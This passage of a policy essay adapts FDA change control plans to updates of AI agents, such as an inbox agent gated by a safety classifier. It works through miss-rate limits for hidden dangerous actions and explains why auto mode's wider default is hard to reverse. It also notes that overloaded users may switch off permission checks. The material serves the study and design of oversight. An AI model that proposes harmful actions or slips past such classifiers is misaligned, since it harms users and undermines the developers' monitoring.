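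In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, including the required scores, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer doesn't need another application to release an update that follows it. The manufacturer can't release an update under the plan if the update fails its test, and a significant change that the plan doesn't cover generally needs a new review.

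The law also limits gradual decline. Many devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an existing one. If that existing device has a change control plan, the new device must be compared with the version authorized before any changes were made under the plan.

A plan for an inbox agent might look like this:

| Update | Covered by the plan? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
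| The classifier blocks one more kind of action | Yes | A check for false alarms, which can follow the release if the danger is urgent |
| The developer retrains the classifier | Yes | A required score on hidden dangerous actions, then a staged release |
| A new model runs the agent | Yes, within a limit on expected harm | Simulated tasks, the hidden actions and a staged release |
| The agent can make payments | No | A new study of payments |
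| The default extends from programmers to all office workers | No | A new study with the new users |

Suppose the old model proposed ten seriously harmful actions per 10,000 sessions and the classifier missed 10% of them, so one got through. The plan allows at most 1.3 to get through per 10,000 sessions. If the new model proposes 12 in the same number of sessions, the classifier can miss at most 10.8% of them (1.3 divided by 12). Missing 40 of 500 hidden test actions would just meet this limit, because the miss rate would be 8% and its 95% confidence interval would extend to about 10.7%. This calculation depends on simulated tasks giving the right proposal rate, so the developer would still need the alarm after release.

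The FDA's scheme works partly because a medical device has a defined intended use, and updates under a plan must stay within it. People use a general agent for almost anything, and an intended use of "helping with office work" could cover both payments and hospital records. A useful plan would therefore have to list tools, types of action and groups of users. Someone other than the developer should also approve the plan, because otherwise the developer could rewrite it whenever an update failed.

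### Why a wider default is hard to take back

Anthropic can turn off auto mode from its own servers, so reversing the default is technically easy. But some customers have organized their work around auto mode. The self-driving company Nuro runs research agents overnight and reviews their results in the morning. If permission prompts returned, an agent that needed approval at midnight would sit idle until someone arrived. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees, and Anthropic says Garner's development process no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. After a sudden reversal, Garner's engineers might hurriedly write new lists that permit too much.

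People also take on more work than they could supervise by hand. Vorwerck observes that reviewing every command becomes a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Someone running six agents would face six streams of prompts and might turn off all permission checks to get the work done.

Going back to prompts could increase harm. Suppose a bad update cuts the classifier's block rate from 89% to 60%, so that 40 out of 100 dangerous commands get through. With prompts, about 86 would get through if users did no better than Anthropic's testers, and about 90 if a quarter of users responded by bypassing the checks and the rest performed like the testers. The developer should therefore keep the last good version of the classifier ready to restore. Prompts make more sense as a fallback when no version works, or for a few actions rare and serious enough that people will read the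 request.

Reversing the change becomes harder as more people depend on the new default, which is a good reason to decide before the release how much harm would justify reversal. Once large customers have built overnight systems around an agent, they will complain loudly about any interruption, while people who lost a file may never learn that others did too. A developer that waits until then to set the threshold will be tempted to put it just above the current level of harm.

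The monitoring plan should also say who bears the burden of proof after an alarm. If the wider default stays in place until someone proves that it is worse, hundreds more harms could occur before there is enough evidence. California put the burden on Waymo, whose cars stay off the state's freeways until the company shows that it has corrected the problem. An agent developer should accept the same burden for irreversible actions. The drawback is that two or three false alarms a year would then interrupt useful work.

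A narrow restriction limits disruption to users. If the alarm for permanent deletion is triggered, the inbox agent can move messages to a 30-day trash folder instead and continue archiving as before. Most users would barely notice, and they could still recover their mail while the developer investigated.
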